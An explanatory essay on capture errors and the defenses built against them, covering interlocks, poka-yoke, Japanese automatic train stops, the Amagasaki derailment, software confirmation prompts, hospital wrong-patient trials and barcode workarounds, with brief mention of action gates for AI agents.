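# Forcing functions, checklists and pointing-and-calling as defenses against capture errors

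## What a capture error is and where a defense can act

A capture error happens when a well-practised routine takes over from the action a person meant to perform. *Human Error* (Hindle and Wong, 2011), a set of lecture slides for computing students, gives a standard example in which someone gets into the car on a Saturday to go to the shop and ends up at work. Most capture errors waste a few minutes, but a few kill people. Industries where that can happen have built defenses that do not rely on the person's own vigilance, such as devices that block the wrong action, checklists, spoken confirmations and second checks by a colleague. A newer question is whether any of these also work on AI agents, meaning language models that carry out a task by calling tools over many steps.

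On the Saturday drive, the driver decides to go to the shop, picks up the keys and backs out onto the road. So far every step is the same as on a weekday, down to the street, roundabout and lane, so the driver has not had to think about the route. The driver then reaches a junction where the shop is to the left and the office is straight on. This junction is the branch point, the step at which the intended action and the habitual one diverge. In the next second or two the driver needs to make a turn that is not part of the weekday routine, but is thinking about a phone call and goes straight on. The driver continues to drive well, in the correct lane and at a sensible speed, all the way to the office car park.

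### Slips, mistakes and capture errors

The driver had the right goal but did the wrong thing, so the error was a slip. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. In *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Norman (1983) described it as a case where the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. A mistake is an error in the goal or the plan itself. Someone who drives to the shop on the one day it is shut has made a mistake, even if they carried out the plan perfectly.

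The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, uses two medical examples to distinguish slips from mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has slipped, while one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake. Teaching the right formula might prevent the mistake, but it would not prevent the tenfold overdose, because that physician already knew the correct dose.

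Capture errors are a kind of slip. Norman described them in 1981: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." His example was a trip to the fish store, which lay along almost the same route as his drive home from the university. He would miss the turn and arrive home without fish. He later wrote in *The Design of Everyday Things* that a capture error requires the two sequences to share a stretch, one to be far more familiar than the other, and attention to lapse where they diverge. The more familiar sequence almost always replaces the less familiar one, so someone driving home would hardly ever end up at the fish store by mistake.

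Reason calls capture errors "strong habit intrusions" and estimates that they make up roughly 40 percent of all absent-minded slips. This figure calls for some caution because people are selective about which slips they write down. For that reason, Norman declined to give any percentages, even though he had examined about 1,000 incidents.

A change of goal, as on the Saturday drive, is only one of the situations in which Reason expects the habit to intrude. Another is a change in the surroundings that calls for a familiar routine to run differently. Six people died in Wales in 1982 when a double-decker bus tried to go under a low railway bridge and lost its top deck. The driver usually covered that route in a single-decker. That he had the taller bus that day "was not in my mind", he told the inquest. (This is close to the border with mistakes, since he presumably did mean to take that road.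 But he knew what he was driving, and the knowledge failed to reach the steering wheel.)

Skill makes capture errors more likely. Beginners have to attend to each step, whereas experts have automated the steps and may be attending to something else when the intended action departs from the usual one. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, of NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed a random sample of 1,299 reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors from the people who made or saw them. They found 75 reports of memory failures by pilots and sorted them into four themes, one of which was "habit capture". Because people choose what to report, these figures can't be used to calculate an error rate per flight. But the pilots were not novices, and the researchers attribute such failures to the way normal memory works in routine tasks. Dismukes and Nowinski's *Prospective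 Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error* describes airline accidents in which the crew left out a simple step they had performed many thousands of times.

### Two levels of control

Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, gave one influential explanation of why a habitual action, such as driving to the office, can replace the intended one. They split the control of action into two levels. The lower level consists of schemas, memory structures that each run some piece of a skilled action, such as braking or following the road to work. Many schemas are active at once. Each has an activation value, which rises when the surroundings match the conditions for that action, and conflicting schemas lower each other's values. A schema takes control when its value passes a threshold, and the threshold may drop with use. Norman and Shallice called this competition contention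 scheduling. It needs no deliberate attention, which is why people can drive and hold a conversation at the same time.

The upper level is a supervisory attentional system, which people need for planning, dealing with trouble, handling new or dangerous tasks and overcoming a strong habit. It influences action only indirectly, by adding activation to one schema or reducing another's, and the schemas then compete as before. Norman and Shallice give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that at the junction "straight on" stands at 6 and "turn left" at 4. Attention to the shop adds 3 to the left turn, which then wins by 7 to 6. If the driver is attending to the phone call at that moment, the left turn stays at 4 and the car goes to the office. Thinking hard about the shop ten minutes earlier helps little, because the extra activation largely disappears once attention moves elsewhere.

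Holding back a habitual step is just as unreliable, because the person has to keep holding back for as long as the temptation lasts. One of the two researchers had resolved to take no more of a very rich dessert, but ate more after a brief lapse of attention.

The theory relies a good deal on introspection, and Norman and Shallice admitted that many of the attention experiments of their day did not test it directly. Reasoning about defenses requires only that a routine can run without attention and that the unusual action needs attention at one particular moment.

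### Why "be more careful" is weak advice

Telling the driver to pay attention does not solve the problem, because the driver does not know that attention is missing, and noticing this would itself take attention. On Norman and Shallice's account, capture errors occur when the supervisory system is not engaged and nothing is monitoring the choice of action.

A driver who means to go to the shop but heads for the office out of habit doesn't feel that anything is wrong. Norman argued in 1981 that catching a slip requires some mechanism to compare the intention with the act, which is possible only if both are at the same level of detail. "Go to the shop" is an abstract goal, while turning a steering wheel is a set of limb movements. Checking the steering reveals no error, because the driver is steering well. The error is only in the destination, which the driver doesn't check until the office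 comes into view.

In *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, Freed and Remington add a further reason, drawn from a computer model of a human operator. In the model, the operator still has the intention in memory but never tries to recall it. Recall takes effort and delays other recall, so in routine work people skip it and act on a default assumption, which takes no effort.

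In their worked example, a simulated air traffic controller hears that the left one of two runways has closed. For the next ten minutes, the controller checks the runway's status before assigning a plane to it. In busy traffic, the radar screen keeps reminding the controller of the closure because it shows one line of approaching planes instead of the usual two. In light traffic, planes don't form a distinct line to either runway, so a closed runway looks the same as an open one. Once the ten minutes run out, the controller may send a heavy plane to the closed runway because it is the longer of the two. The scenario is hypothetical and the ten minutes are a setting in the model, so the example explains how such errors could arise but doesn't measure how often they do. If the explanation is roughly right, people told to be careful would check more for a while, then stop without anyone noticing.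 The danger would also be greater in quiet periods, when people have least reason to suspect it.

People are poor at staying continually alert, according to Norman's essay on the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1. Close attention can also disrupt a practised action. Norman and Shallice expected deliberate control to make such an action slower and less smooth, and Reason advises against concentrating on your feet while running downstairs two steps at a time.

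Norman's Phobos essay is mostly a complaint about blame. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands, which set off a test sequence meant for use on the ground. The spacecraft went into a tumble and never recovered, and the controller was barred from later work on the mission. Norman wanted to know why the command language allowed one missing letter to do that. Reason offers some evidence for the same view from British railways, where a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. Those cases surely involved a mixture of errors, and capture errors were at most some of them. But if careless drivers were the main problem, the cases should have been spread more evenly along the line.

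### Four places for a defense

For a capture error to do lasting harm, several things have to go wrong. A cue or a run of shared steps starts the familiar routine. The person's attention is elsewhere at the point where the intended action departs from that routine. The person is able to carry out the wrong action, and nobody can reverse it in time. A defense can prevent the harm by stopping any one of these.

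| Place | On the Saturday drive | Defenses that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue or the shared steps | Set off in the other direction | Procedures and controls that differ from the first step |
| Bring attention back at the branch point | A passenger says "left here" | Checklists, pointing and calling, warnings, a colleague's check before the action |
| Block the wrong action | A barrier across the road to the office | Interlocks, lockouts, hard stops in software, action gates for AI agents |
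| Make the wrong action reversible | Turn round and drive back | Undo functions, delays before an action becomes final, a check while correction is still possible |

Removing the shared steps is the most direct defense, because the wrong routine never starts. Norman advises designers to avoid procedures that begin with the same steps and then diverge, and to make sequences differ from the start wherever possible. This conflicts with his praise of consistency in the same book. Consistency lets people apply what they learned on one system to another, but it also gives procedures the same opening steps. A designer has to decide which pairs of tasks are dangerous enough to justify the awkwardness of making them start differently. Many shared steps are also beyond anyone's control; a driver, for example, cannot change where the office is.

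The next option is to let the routine run and interrupt it at the branch point. Checklists do this when a task changes phase. Pointing and calling, a Japanese railway practice, has the worker look at a target, point at it and say its name or state aloud before acting. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) connects the practice to the supervisory system that Norman and Shallice described. A colleague's check relies on another person's attention. Timing matters a lot for all of these defenses. Freed and Remington propose an icon for the closed runway that appears only in light traffic, when the controller has lost the natural reminder and the screen has room. A permanent icon would add clutter and make habituation likely, in which people attend less and less to a signal that keeps repeating and rarely matters. Responding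 to a reminder can also become a routine that people perform while thinking about something else.

A block, on the other hand, works even if attention never comes back. Such a block is called a forcing function, a constraint that prevents the next step until some required condition holds. Many cars will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake. But the device has to be able to detect the wrong action, which rules out many cases. A car can sense a foot on the brake, but it cannot distinguish an accidental Saturday drive to the office from a weekend shift, because the change of plan exists only in the driver's head. Driving to the office is the right action on most days, which is how it became a habit. Blocks also get in the way of ordinary work, and Norman observes that many people respond by disabling them.

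Reversibility limits the harm from an error rather than preventing it. The Saturday driver can undo his mistake and loses only half an hour, but neither the bus driver's error in Wales nor the Phobos 1 error could be undone. An undo has to remain available until someone notices the error, which can take a while. A person in Norman's 1981 collection poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. The error also must not disable the undo. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was waiting for a command would destroy the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage.

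## Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

Norman divided forcing functions into three kinds. An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. A lock-in prevents anyone from stopping an operation too early. A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous action. Most of these devices sense some state, compare it with a required condition, hold back the next step if the two don't match, and release it when they do.

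### Everyday devices

A microwave oven will not heat with its door open. Switches in the latch sense whether the door is shut, and the start button does nothing until it is. The switches also cut the power if someone opens the door during cooking. Many people stop the oven by opening the door instead of pressing the stop button, and the interlock makes this habit harmless.

The brake-to-shift interlock in an automatic car uses a small electrically operated pin to hold the shift lever in park until the driver presses the brake pedal. This prevents the driver from setting the car in motion by shifting out of park without a foot on the brake. But once the pin withdraws, the lever can move to any gear, so the interlock doesn't stop a driver who means to reverse out of a garage from selecting drive out of habit.

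Most cash machines return the card before they pay out. If the cash came first, the job would feel finished once customers had it, and they could easily forget the card. Psychologists call this a postcompletion error, which means omitting a leftover step after reaching the main goal. To prevent it, the machine holds the cash until a sensor in the slot detects that the card is gone. This works because hardly anyone walks away without the money they came for. Design with Intent's *Errorproofing Lens*, a set of design patterns by Dan Lockton, David Harrison and Neville Stanton, classes this design as an interlock, along with the microwave door.

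Word processors use a lock-in when someone tries to quit with unsaved work. The program records whether the document has changed since the last save. If it has, the program stays open until the user saves the changes or discards them. That helps someone who closes every window at the end of the day without thinking, although discarding takes one click and people can click out of habit too. (A hard stop is a software block that leaves out that click.)

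Norman's example of a lockout is a gate across the stairs to a basement. People escaping a fire can easily run past the ground floor into the basement, where they may find no way out. The gate interrupts their run at the ground floor. It is in the way even when there is no fire, so anyone who often carries boxes to the basement will be tempted to prop it open.

### Mistake-proofing in factories

Shigeo Shingo, an engineer associated with Toyota's production system, developed similar devices for factories in the 1960s. He called them poka-yoke, which means mistake-proofing. An earlier name, baka-yoke, meant fool-proofing and was less respectful to workers. Shingo assumed people would keep making mistakes and wanted to catch each one before it became a defective product.

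In one factory, workers assembling a small switch often forgot to put a spring under one of its buttons. Shingo had them first put two springs in a holder, then move them into the switch. If a spring was left in the holder, the switch was missing one.

Shingo distinguished control devices, which stop the process, from warning devices, which only alert the worker. The spring holder is a warning device, since a worker can still pass on the switch while a spring sits in the holder. Wan and Bolton's *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* describes a control device from Shingo's work. Workers on a conveyor line had to fit a screw to each unit, and sometimes they missed one. The factory added a mechanism that detected whether the worker had picked up a screw for the passing unit. If not, the conveyor stopped with that unit still in front of the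 worker.

That mechanism sensed only that a worker had picked up a screw, so a worker who was then distracted could presumably still let the unit go by without installing it. Many forcing functions sense something easier to detect in place of the thing that matters. The difference between the two can be dangerous, as Japanese railways later found.

### What the device has to sense

A device can block only errors it can sense, so it may catch some capture errors and miss others. In another of Shingo's cases, workers read a list of parts off a specification chart, took the parts from boxes on a shelf and sometimes reached into the wrong box. The factory fitted the boxes with automatic lids, so that loading a chart opened the boxes that held the listed parts and locked the others.

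Suppose a worker has built model X for months, using a part from box 3, and today has to build model Y, which uses a part from box 7. The worker reads the chart correctly but starts thinking about something else and reaches for box 3. Its lid is locked, which stops the error whether or not the worker is paying attention. This works because the chart for model Y is loaded and reaching for box 3 is physically different from reaching for box 7.

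Suppose the habit takes over one step earlier, and the person setting up the workstation loads the chart for model X. Box 3 opens and box 7 locks. A worker who remembers that today's order is for model Y can't reach the right part. One who has forgotten will build the wrong model all morning, because the lids follow whatever chart is loaded and nothing checks the chart against the order. A scanner that read the model number from the order form would prevent this error, as long as the office had typed the right number.

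The lids work because the intention is recorded in a form that a machine can read. An action gate for an AI agent also needs a record of what the agent is supposed to be doing.

### Choosing the least restrictive block

Wan and Bolton, engineers at the University at Buffalo, wanted a rule for choosing among these blocks. Norman's categories describe what each kind does but don't show which one will fix a particular error. Their method starts with a model of the task, broken down into activities and single actions. The analyst identifies the set of actions in the correct activity, A, and the set in the activity that intrudes on it, B. The choice of block depends on how much A and B overlap.

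| Relation between the sets | Example | Blocks that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Every action in B is also in A | Fitting a screw to the next unit and skipping this one | Interlock only |
| The sets share some actions, but B also has actions of its own | Driving to the office instead of the shop | Interlock, lock-in or lockout |
| The sets share no actions | Taking a part from the wrong box | Any of them, with a lockout preferred |

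In the screw example the two activities consist of identical actions, so a device that prohibited the wrong ones would prohibit the right ones as well. Only the order separates them, and enforcing order takes an interlock. With the part boxes, it is enough to lock the wrong boxes and leave everything else alone. (The drive to the office is not one of Wan and Bolton's own examples, but it fits their middle case.)

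Omissions fit the same scheme. Someone who skips a step starts a later one too early, so the later step counts as the intruding activity. The last step of a task is an exception because there is no later step for a device to block. For that case, Wan and Bolton recommend reordering the task so that it ends with its main goal, as it does at the cash machine.

They rank an interlock as the most restrictive block, followed by a lock-in and then a lockout, and they advise designers to use the least restrictive one that prevents the error. Their lock-in differs a little from Norman's because it permits only the actions that belong to the current task, in any order. They advise restraint to preserve resilience, a system's ability to keep working or recover when something goes wrong. That ability often comes from people improvising, and every block rules out some improvisation. For instance, some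 cars will not start unless the fuel cap is in place, which prevents drivers from leaving with the nozzle still in the tank. But a driver who has lost the cap would be stuck at the pump.

There is little evidence for the method. Wan and Bolton tried it on two of Shingo's cases, the screws and the part boxes, and it recommended the kind of device that the factories had already installed. This shows that the rule is sensible, but not that designers who use it prevent more errors than those who don't. They also used the number of actions left open as a rough indicator of resilience instead of measuring it.

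The method also assumes that the analyst knows which activity is correct, but for the driver in the table, the correct activity depends on the day. Wan and Bolton acknowledge that designers may often lack an accurate task model or exact knowledge of the error.

### Automatic train stops in Japan

The correct action is easier to specify on railways, because a train must not pass a red signal whatever the driver intends. Even so, Japanese railways moved from warning drivers to stopping trains automatically only after several fatal accidents.

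On 15 October 1956, an express train ran through Rokken station, overran a stop signal and derailed. A train from the opposite direction hit it about 20 seconds later, and 42 people died. Investigators could not determine whether the driver had misread the signal or the staff had operated it late. Japanese National Railways, the state operator, then began installing an audible alarm for drivers approaching a stop signal. In Shingo's terms, this was a warning device. The driver still had to apply the brakes (Nakamura, 2017, *The risk of derailment and collision*).

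The alarm was not enough to prevent the accident at Mikawashima in Tokyo on 3 May 1962. According to Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima*, a freight train missed a red signal where its line joined the main one. The points kept it from running onto the main line by sending it into a safety siding, but it was going too fast to stop there and derailed across the outbound track. Ten seconds later an outbound passenger train hit it. At that point there were only 25 injuries. Passengers then opened the doors with emergency handles and started walking back along the inbound track. Nearly six minutes after the outbound train crashed, an inbound train ran into them and the wreckage. The accident killed 160 people.

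The emergency handles were a response to an earlier disaster. In 1951 a train caught fire at Sakuragi-cho, and 106 people died after a short circuit prevented the crew from opening the doors. Passengers couldn't open the doors themselves, a restriction that had kept them off the track but now trapped them in a burning train. After Mikawashima the railway changed its policy from avoiding stops wherever possible to stopping trains as soon as any accident happened. Ten years later a burning train stopped inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which made that disaster worse. These cases are better evidence than the lost fuel cap that a fixed constraint can kill people in a situation its designers didn't foresee.

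Japanese National Railways also decided it needed a device to stop trains when drivers missed a signal. Within about four years it had fitted automatic train stop (ATS) on all its lines. The common version, ATS-S, had a coil beside the track well before each signal. If the signal was red, the coil triggered a bell in the cab. The driver then had five seconds to start braking and press a confirmation button, or the emergency brake came on. Nippon Foundation's *Transition of Automatic Train Protection Devices* reports a marked fall in collisions and derailments after the change. The new policy of stopping trains promptly and the introduction of train radio may account for some of the fall, but ATS must have helped, since it stopped trains when drivers failed to respond.

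However, once the driver had pressed the button, the system did nothing more, even if the driver then released the brake or sped up by mistake. The position of the coils made this worse. They had to give trains with weak brakes enough warning, so in trains with strong brakes the bell rang too early, when a driver could confirm it and carry on for a while. This happened constantly on busy lines around Tokyo, so drivers got a lot of practice at pressing the button without stopping.

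On 5 December 1988 a driver at Higashi-Nakano confirmed the alarm, failed to brake and hit another train, killing two people and injuring 116. Nakamura attributes the failure to how often the alarm rang and drivers confirmed it. This looks much like a capture error, in which the practised confirmation replaced the response to a red signal, though Nakamura doesn't use the term and the account doesn't establish what the driver was thinking. ATS-S was partly a control device and partly a warning, because it forced the driver to press a button but relied on the driver's attention for everything after that.

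East Japan Railway's remedy was to speed up its installation of ATS-P, a newer system that checks the train's speed. A trackside coil transmits the distance to the red signal, and equipment on the train calculates how fast it can be going at each point and still stop in time. If the train exceeds that speed, the brakes come on, whatever the driver has confirmed. By March 2010 the system covered 95 percent of the company's traffic, and the company had had no fatal collision since Higashi-Nakano. Fatal collisions were already rare, so that record alone can't show how much of the improvement came from ATS-P.

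West Japan Railway developed ATS-SW, an apparently cheaper intermediate system that uses pairs of coils to measure speed at particular points. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *ＪＲ西日本 福知山線列車脱線事故 事故調査報告書に関する解説*, a guide to the official report on the Amagasaki derailment, explains how it differs from ATS-P. A driver can in theory pass an ATS-SW check at a safe speed and then accelerate. If the check detects a speeding train, the system applies the emergency brake, and the driver has to contact the control room and reset the equipment before moving again. On a curve, ATS-P uses the ordinary brakes to slow the train to the limit and then releases them. The train doesn't have to stop and the driver doesn't have to reset anything, so a correct intervention causes very little delay.

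### The unprotected curve at Amagasaki

Both systems could also protect sharp curves, but in April 2005 neither protected the curve near Amagasaki, where the speed limit was 70 kilometres per hour. On the morning of 25 April, a commuter train entered the curve at about 116 kilometres per hour, derailed and hit an apartment building (Adachi, 2025, *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan*). The driver and 106 passengers died.

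The train had ATS, which had intervened earlier that morning. While bringing the empty train into Takarazuka station, the driver took a set of points at about 65 kilometres per hour, where the limit was 40. The emergency brake came on shortly afterwards because the driver had failed to confirm an alarm for a red signal ahead, not because of the train's speed at the points. At the Amagasaki curve there was no red signal to set off an alarm, and no equipment to compare the train's speed with the limit.

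Investigators concluded that the driver braked late because his attention was on the radio. He had overrun the platform at the previous stop, and the conductor was reporting this to the control room. He was probably also thinking up an excuse, since he feared the company's punitive retraining. This was a lapse of attention, but nothing shows that it was a capture error, in which he would have slipped into another routine. Another driver told investigators about entering the same curve too fast, also while thinking up excuses.

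A speed check would have slowed the train before the curve and, in the Japan Transport Safety Board's view, prevented the accident. West Japan Railway already had such checks on some faster lines and was installing them on this one. The company had included this installation in its investment plans since the 1998 financial year, but management did not approve the spending until September 2003, and the system was due to enter service in June 2005. At the time of the accident, the installation was 83 percent complete, but contractors had not yet placed the coils at this curve.

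The law did not require speed checks on curves at the time. More than 600,000 trains had taken this curve safely in the nine years since the railway had rebuilt it with a tighter radius. The known derailments from speeding on curves also looked like special cases, mostly freight trains running away down long slopes in Hokkaido. A record like that makes a block hard to justify in a budget, even though it does little to predict what the next distracted driver will do. In 2006 the government made the checks compulsory, which meant adding them to more than 2,500 curves. According to Osaka Prefecture's *鉄道交通の安全*, a regional rail safety plan, the installations with a legal deadline were complete by June 2016.

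### The seat-belt interlock

A federal rule led manufacturers to fit most 1974 American cars with a seat-belt ignition interlock, though cars later went back to a warning. The engine would not start if a sensor detected weight on a front seat and a switch detected that its belt was unfastened. The sensors responded to any weight, so a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting.

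Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. Many unplugged the wiring under the seat or had a mechanic disconnect it so that the car would start with the belts unfastened. Voters complained to Congress, where opponents argued that the device was unreliable and that the government should not force adults to protect themselves. In October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring the interlock and limited any compulsory warning buzzer to the eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

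The seat-belt interlock had engineering faults, but its purpose was also harder to achieve than the microwave door's. Most Americans did not wear seat belts in the early 1970s, and many of those whose cars would not start had chosen not to buckle up rather than forgotten to. A forcing function against slips helps people do what they already meant to do, so they have little reason to resist it. The brake-to-shift interlock, for example, only requires drivers to press a pedal they were about to press anyway, and few ever notice it.

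## Hard stops, warnings and confirmation prompts in software

Software can block a wrong action without pins or sensors, because every command passes through the program. Designers often choose a milder defense, a box with the question "Are you sure?" and a button to continue. Users can learn to click the button without reconsidering the action, just as drivers on Japanese railways learned to confirm the ATS-S alarm without braking.

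### Why a confirmation box fails

Suppose an office worker deletes old files every Friday. For each one, she selects the file, presses delete and clicks "Yes" in the confirmation box. After a few weeks, clicking "Yes" has become an automatic part of deleting a file. One Friday she selects this year's budget instead of last year's, which is next to it in the list. When the box appears, she clicks "Yes" before reading it.

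The designer meant the confirmation box to bring the user's attention back before the file disappeared. But she has seen it so often that it now cues the next step in her routine. Reading it might not have helped much either, because she does want to delete a file. Her mistake is about which file she is deleting, and the message doesn't name the file.

Such a box is also nearly always unnecessary. In hospitals, practitioners place more than 99.9 percent of orders for the correct patient, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. If a box asked them to confirm the patient on every order, the right answer would almost always be "yes". It's reasonable for people to stop thinking about a question like that, and they will then miss the rare order for the wrong patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*,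 a 2026 paper, describes the same process for allergy warnings, where repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit.

### Clicking compared with retyping

A prompt can instead require an answer that changes from case to case. The best test of this idea comes from hospitals where staff order drugs and tests on a computer and can easily place an order in the wrong patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes an incident in which someone ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn listed as "MC Jane Doe" ("MC" stood for "male child"), mistaking the baby's record for the mother's.

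In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted such errors by searching hospital records for orders that someone placed for one patient, promptly withdrew, and then placed for a different patient. They checked 223 of these events and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders. From this pattern they estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

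They then ran a randomized trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 staff and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw no prompt. The second saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and dismissed it with one click. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen (Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes both prompts).

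| Prompt | Odds of a withdrawn and re-entered order, compared with no prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm identity | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Retype identity | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Because these errors are rare, the odds are nearly the same as the risk, so clicking prevented about 16 percent of the errors and retyping about 40 percent. The click-through box displayed the details that someone would need to notice the error. A plain "Are you sure?" box would probably have done worse, although the trial didn't include one.

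Retyping probably works better because it makes people use their own idea of who the patient is. Someone who believes the mother's record is open will type her sex and age, and neither will match a newborn boy's record. But if the patient's details are visible elsewhere on the screen, people can copy them without thinking about the patient. This may be one reason retyping left more than half of the errors in place.

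The trial counted only errors that people noticed and corrected themselves, so it left out the dangerous ones, the wrong orders that nobody withdrew. Retyping probably prevents some of those too, but the trial didn't measure how many.

Shorter studies found similar effects. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35 percent fall in near misses during an eight-week project that used retyping. It also cites a study by Green and colleagues, who used a dialog box that users could not close for 2.5 seconds and recorded a short-term fall of 30 percent. None of this shows how well people respond after several years of retyping. In the emergency department, retyping added 6.2 seconds to a session at first, but only 4 seconds for staff who knew the system well. Those staff may have become faster at typing or may have been giving the task less thought.

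Adelman and colleagues found that retyping added 6.6 seconds per session, or 1.8 hours per 1,000 sessions. If one session in 1,000 involves the wrong patient and retyping prevents 40 percent of these errors, staff spend about four and a half hours retyping for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if the order is for a dangerous drug, but not if it is for a routine blood test that someone would have cancelled a minute later.

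Photographs may help without taking any extra time. The study of patient photographs covered 2,558,746 orders for 71,851 patients, and staff placed fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's picture appeared at the top of the record. This was not a randomized trial, so patients with photographs may have differed from the rest in other ways. Staff could also stop noticing the photographs after a while, though the picture does change with every patient.

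### A hard stop that changed prescribing

In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a block that clinicians couldn't simply click away when they prescribed warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some kept doing it.

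*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the block worked. When a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, a window stopped the order and explained why. To proceed, the clinician had to stop the other drug, phone the pharmacy, or enter in the window that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because the pneumonia option did not involve a pharmacist. Clinicians used that option for only seven alerts.

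The researchers randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the block and 986 to the existing phone calls. They counted a success whenever a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The success rate was 57 percent for the 194 alerts in the block group and 13.5 percent for the 148 orders in the phone-call group that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar reported an 88 percent lower likelihood of reordering, but this appears to be a reduction in the odds. The reorder rate was 43 percent with the block, half the 86.5 percent with phone calls.

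That is still a very large effect for software. But even though getting past the block took a phone call, the success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily. The two groups still differed at the end.

The block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get appropriate preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the block to the control group, but it now considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early.

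Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody had reviewed how many patients on both drugs went on to bleed. The block had a similar problem to the car that won't start without its fuel cap. The software could detect that both drugs were on a patient's list, but not how urgently the patient needed them both.

Many of the blocked orders were probably not slips. One doctor may know about the interaction but decide that the infection is more dangerous. Another may prescribe the usual antibiotic out of habit and forget that the patient takes warfarin. The interruption would help the second doctor but hinder the first, and the trial counted both cases the same way.

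### Barcodes and the ways around them

A barcode check identifies the patient and the drug by scanning them instead of relying on someone's memory. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans the packet and the patient's wristband, and the software compares both with the electronic record of what the patient is due. If a nurse who always starts with bed 4 goes there out of habit with a drug meant for bed 6, the wristband won't match.

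*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) compared hospital units before and after they adopted a bar-code system. Across 14,041 observed administrations, errors unrelated to timing fell from 11.5 to 6.8 percent, and errors with the potential to harm the patient fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent. Mistakes in copying out orders, which had affected 6.1 percent of orders, disappeared. The researchers did not randomize the units, so other changes at the hospital could account for part of the improvement.

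A more recent Dutch study, *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, found a smaller drop in errors, from 19.5 percent of administrations to 15.8 percent. The hospital introduced barcode scanning and centrally packed single doses at the same time, so it's impossible to tell which of them helped.

These systems identify a patient by a barcode, which is reliable only while it is attached to the patient. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the systems' logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround, or unofficial ways of doing a job that bypass a safeguard. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or rings on their belts.

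| Workaround | What the scan still confirms | Error that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a copy of a patient's barcode | The drug matches the patient on the copy | The nurse gives the drug to someone else |
| Scanning one packet several times to make up a full dose | That one packet is correct | Another packet holds a different drug or strength |
| Taking tablets out first and scanning the empty packets | The packets were correct | Loose tablets with no label get mixed up |
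| Leaving the cart in the corridor and taking only the scanner inside | Whether the patient matches, but the alarm is on the cart | The nurse doesn't see the alarm |

Nurses did this for reasons other than carelessness. Koppel and colleagues listed 31 kinds of cause, including smudged labels, flat batteries, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Some carts were too big to fit through the door, and nurses sometimes skipped scanning a wristband because the patient was asleep. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, found that many of the same problems persist, such as unusable barcodes, interruptions and systems that fit badly with the work.

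In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of drugs and 4.2 percent of patients. These logs miss some of the most dangerous workarounds, such as scanning a copied barcode on a doorjamb, which is logged as a correct scan. Direct observation produces much higher figures. In four Dutch hospitals, observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of almost 6,000 administrations, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* explains that the observers did not reveal what they were watching for.

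A workaround is deliberate, so it isn't a slip, but it removes the protection against slips. A nurse who carries copied barcodes can scan the right one for bed 6 and then walk to bed 4 out of habit.

### How often clinicians override warnings

Most drug interaction warnings are much weaker than the one in the Philadelphia trial, and clinicians override most of them. In a 2026 systematic review of 44 studies, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed estimated an overall override rate of 79.8 percent, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

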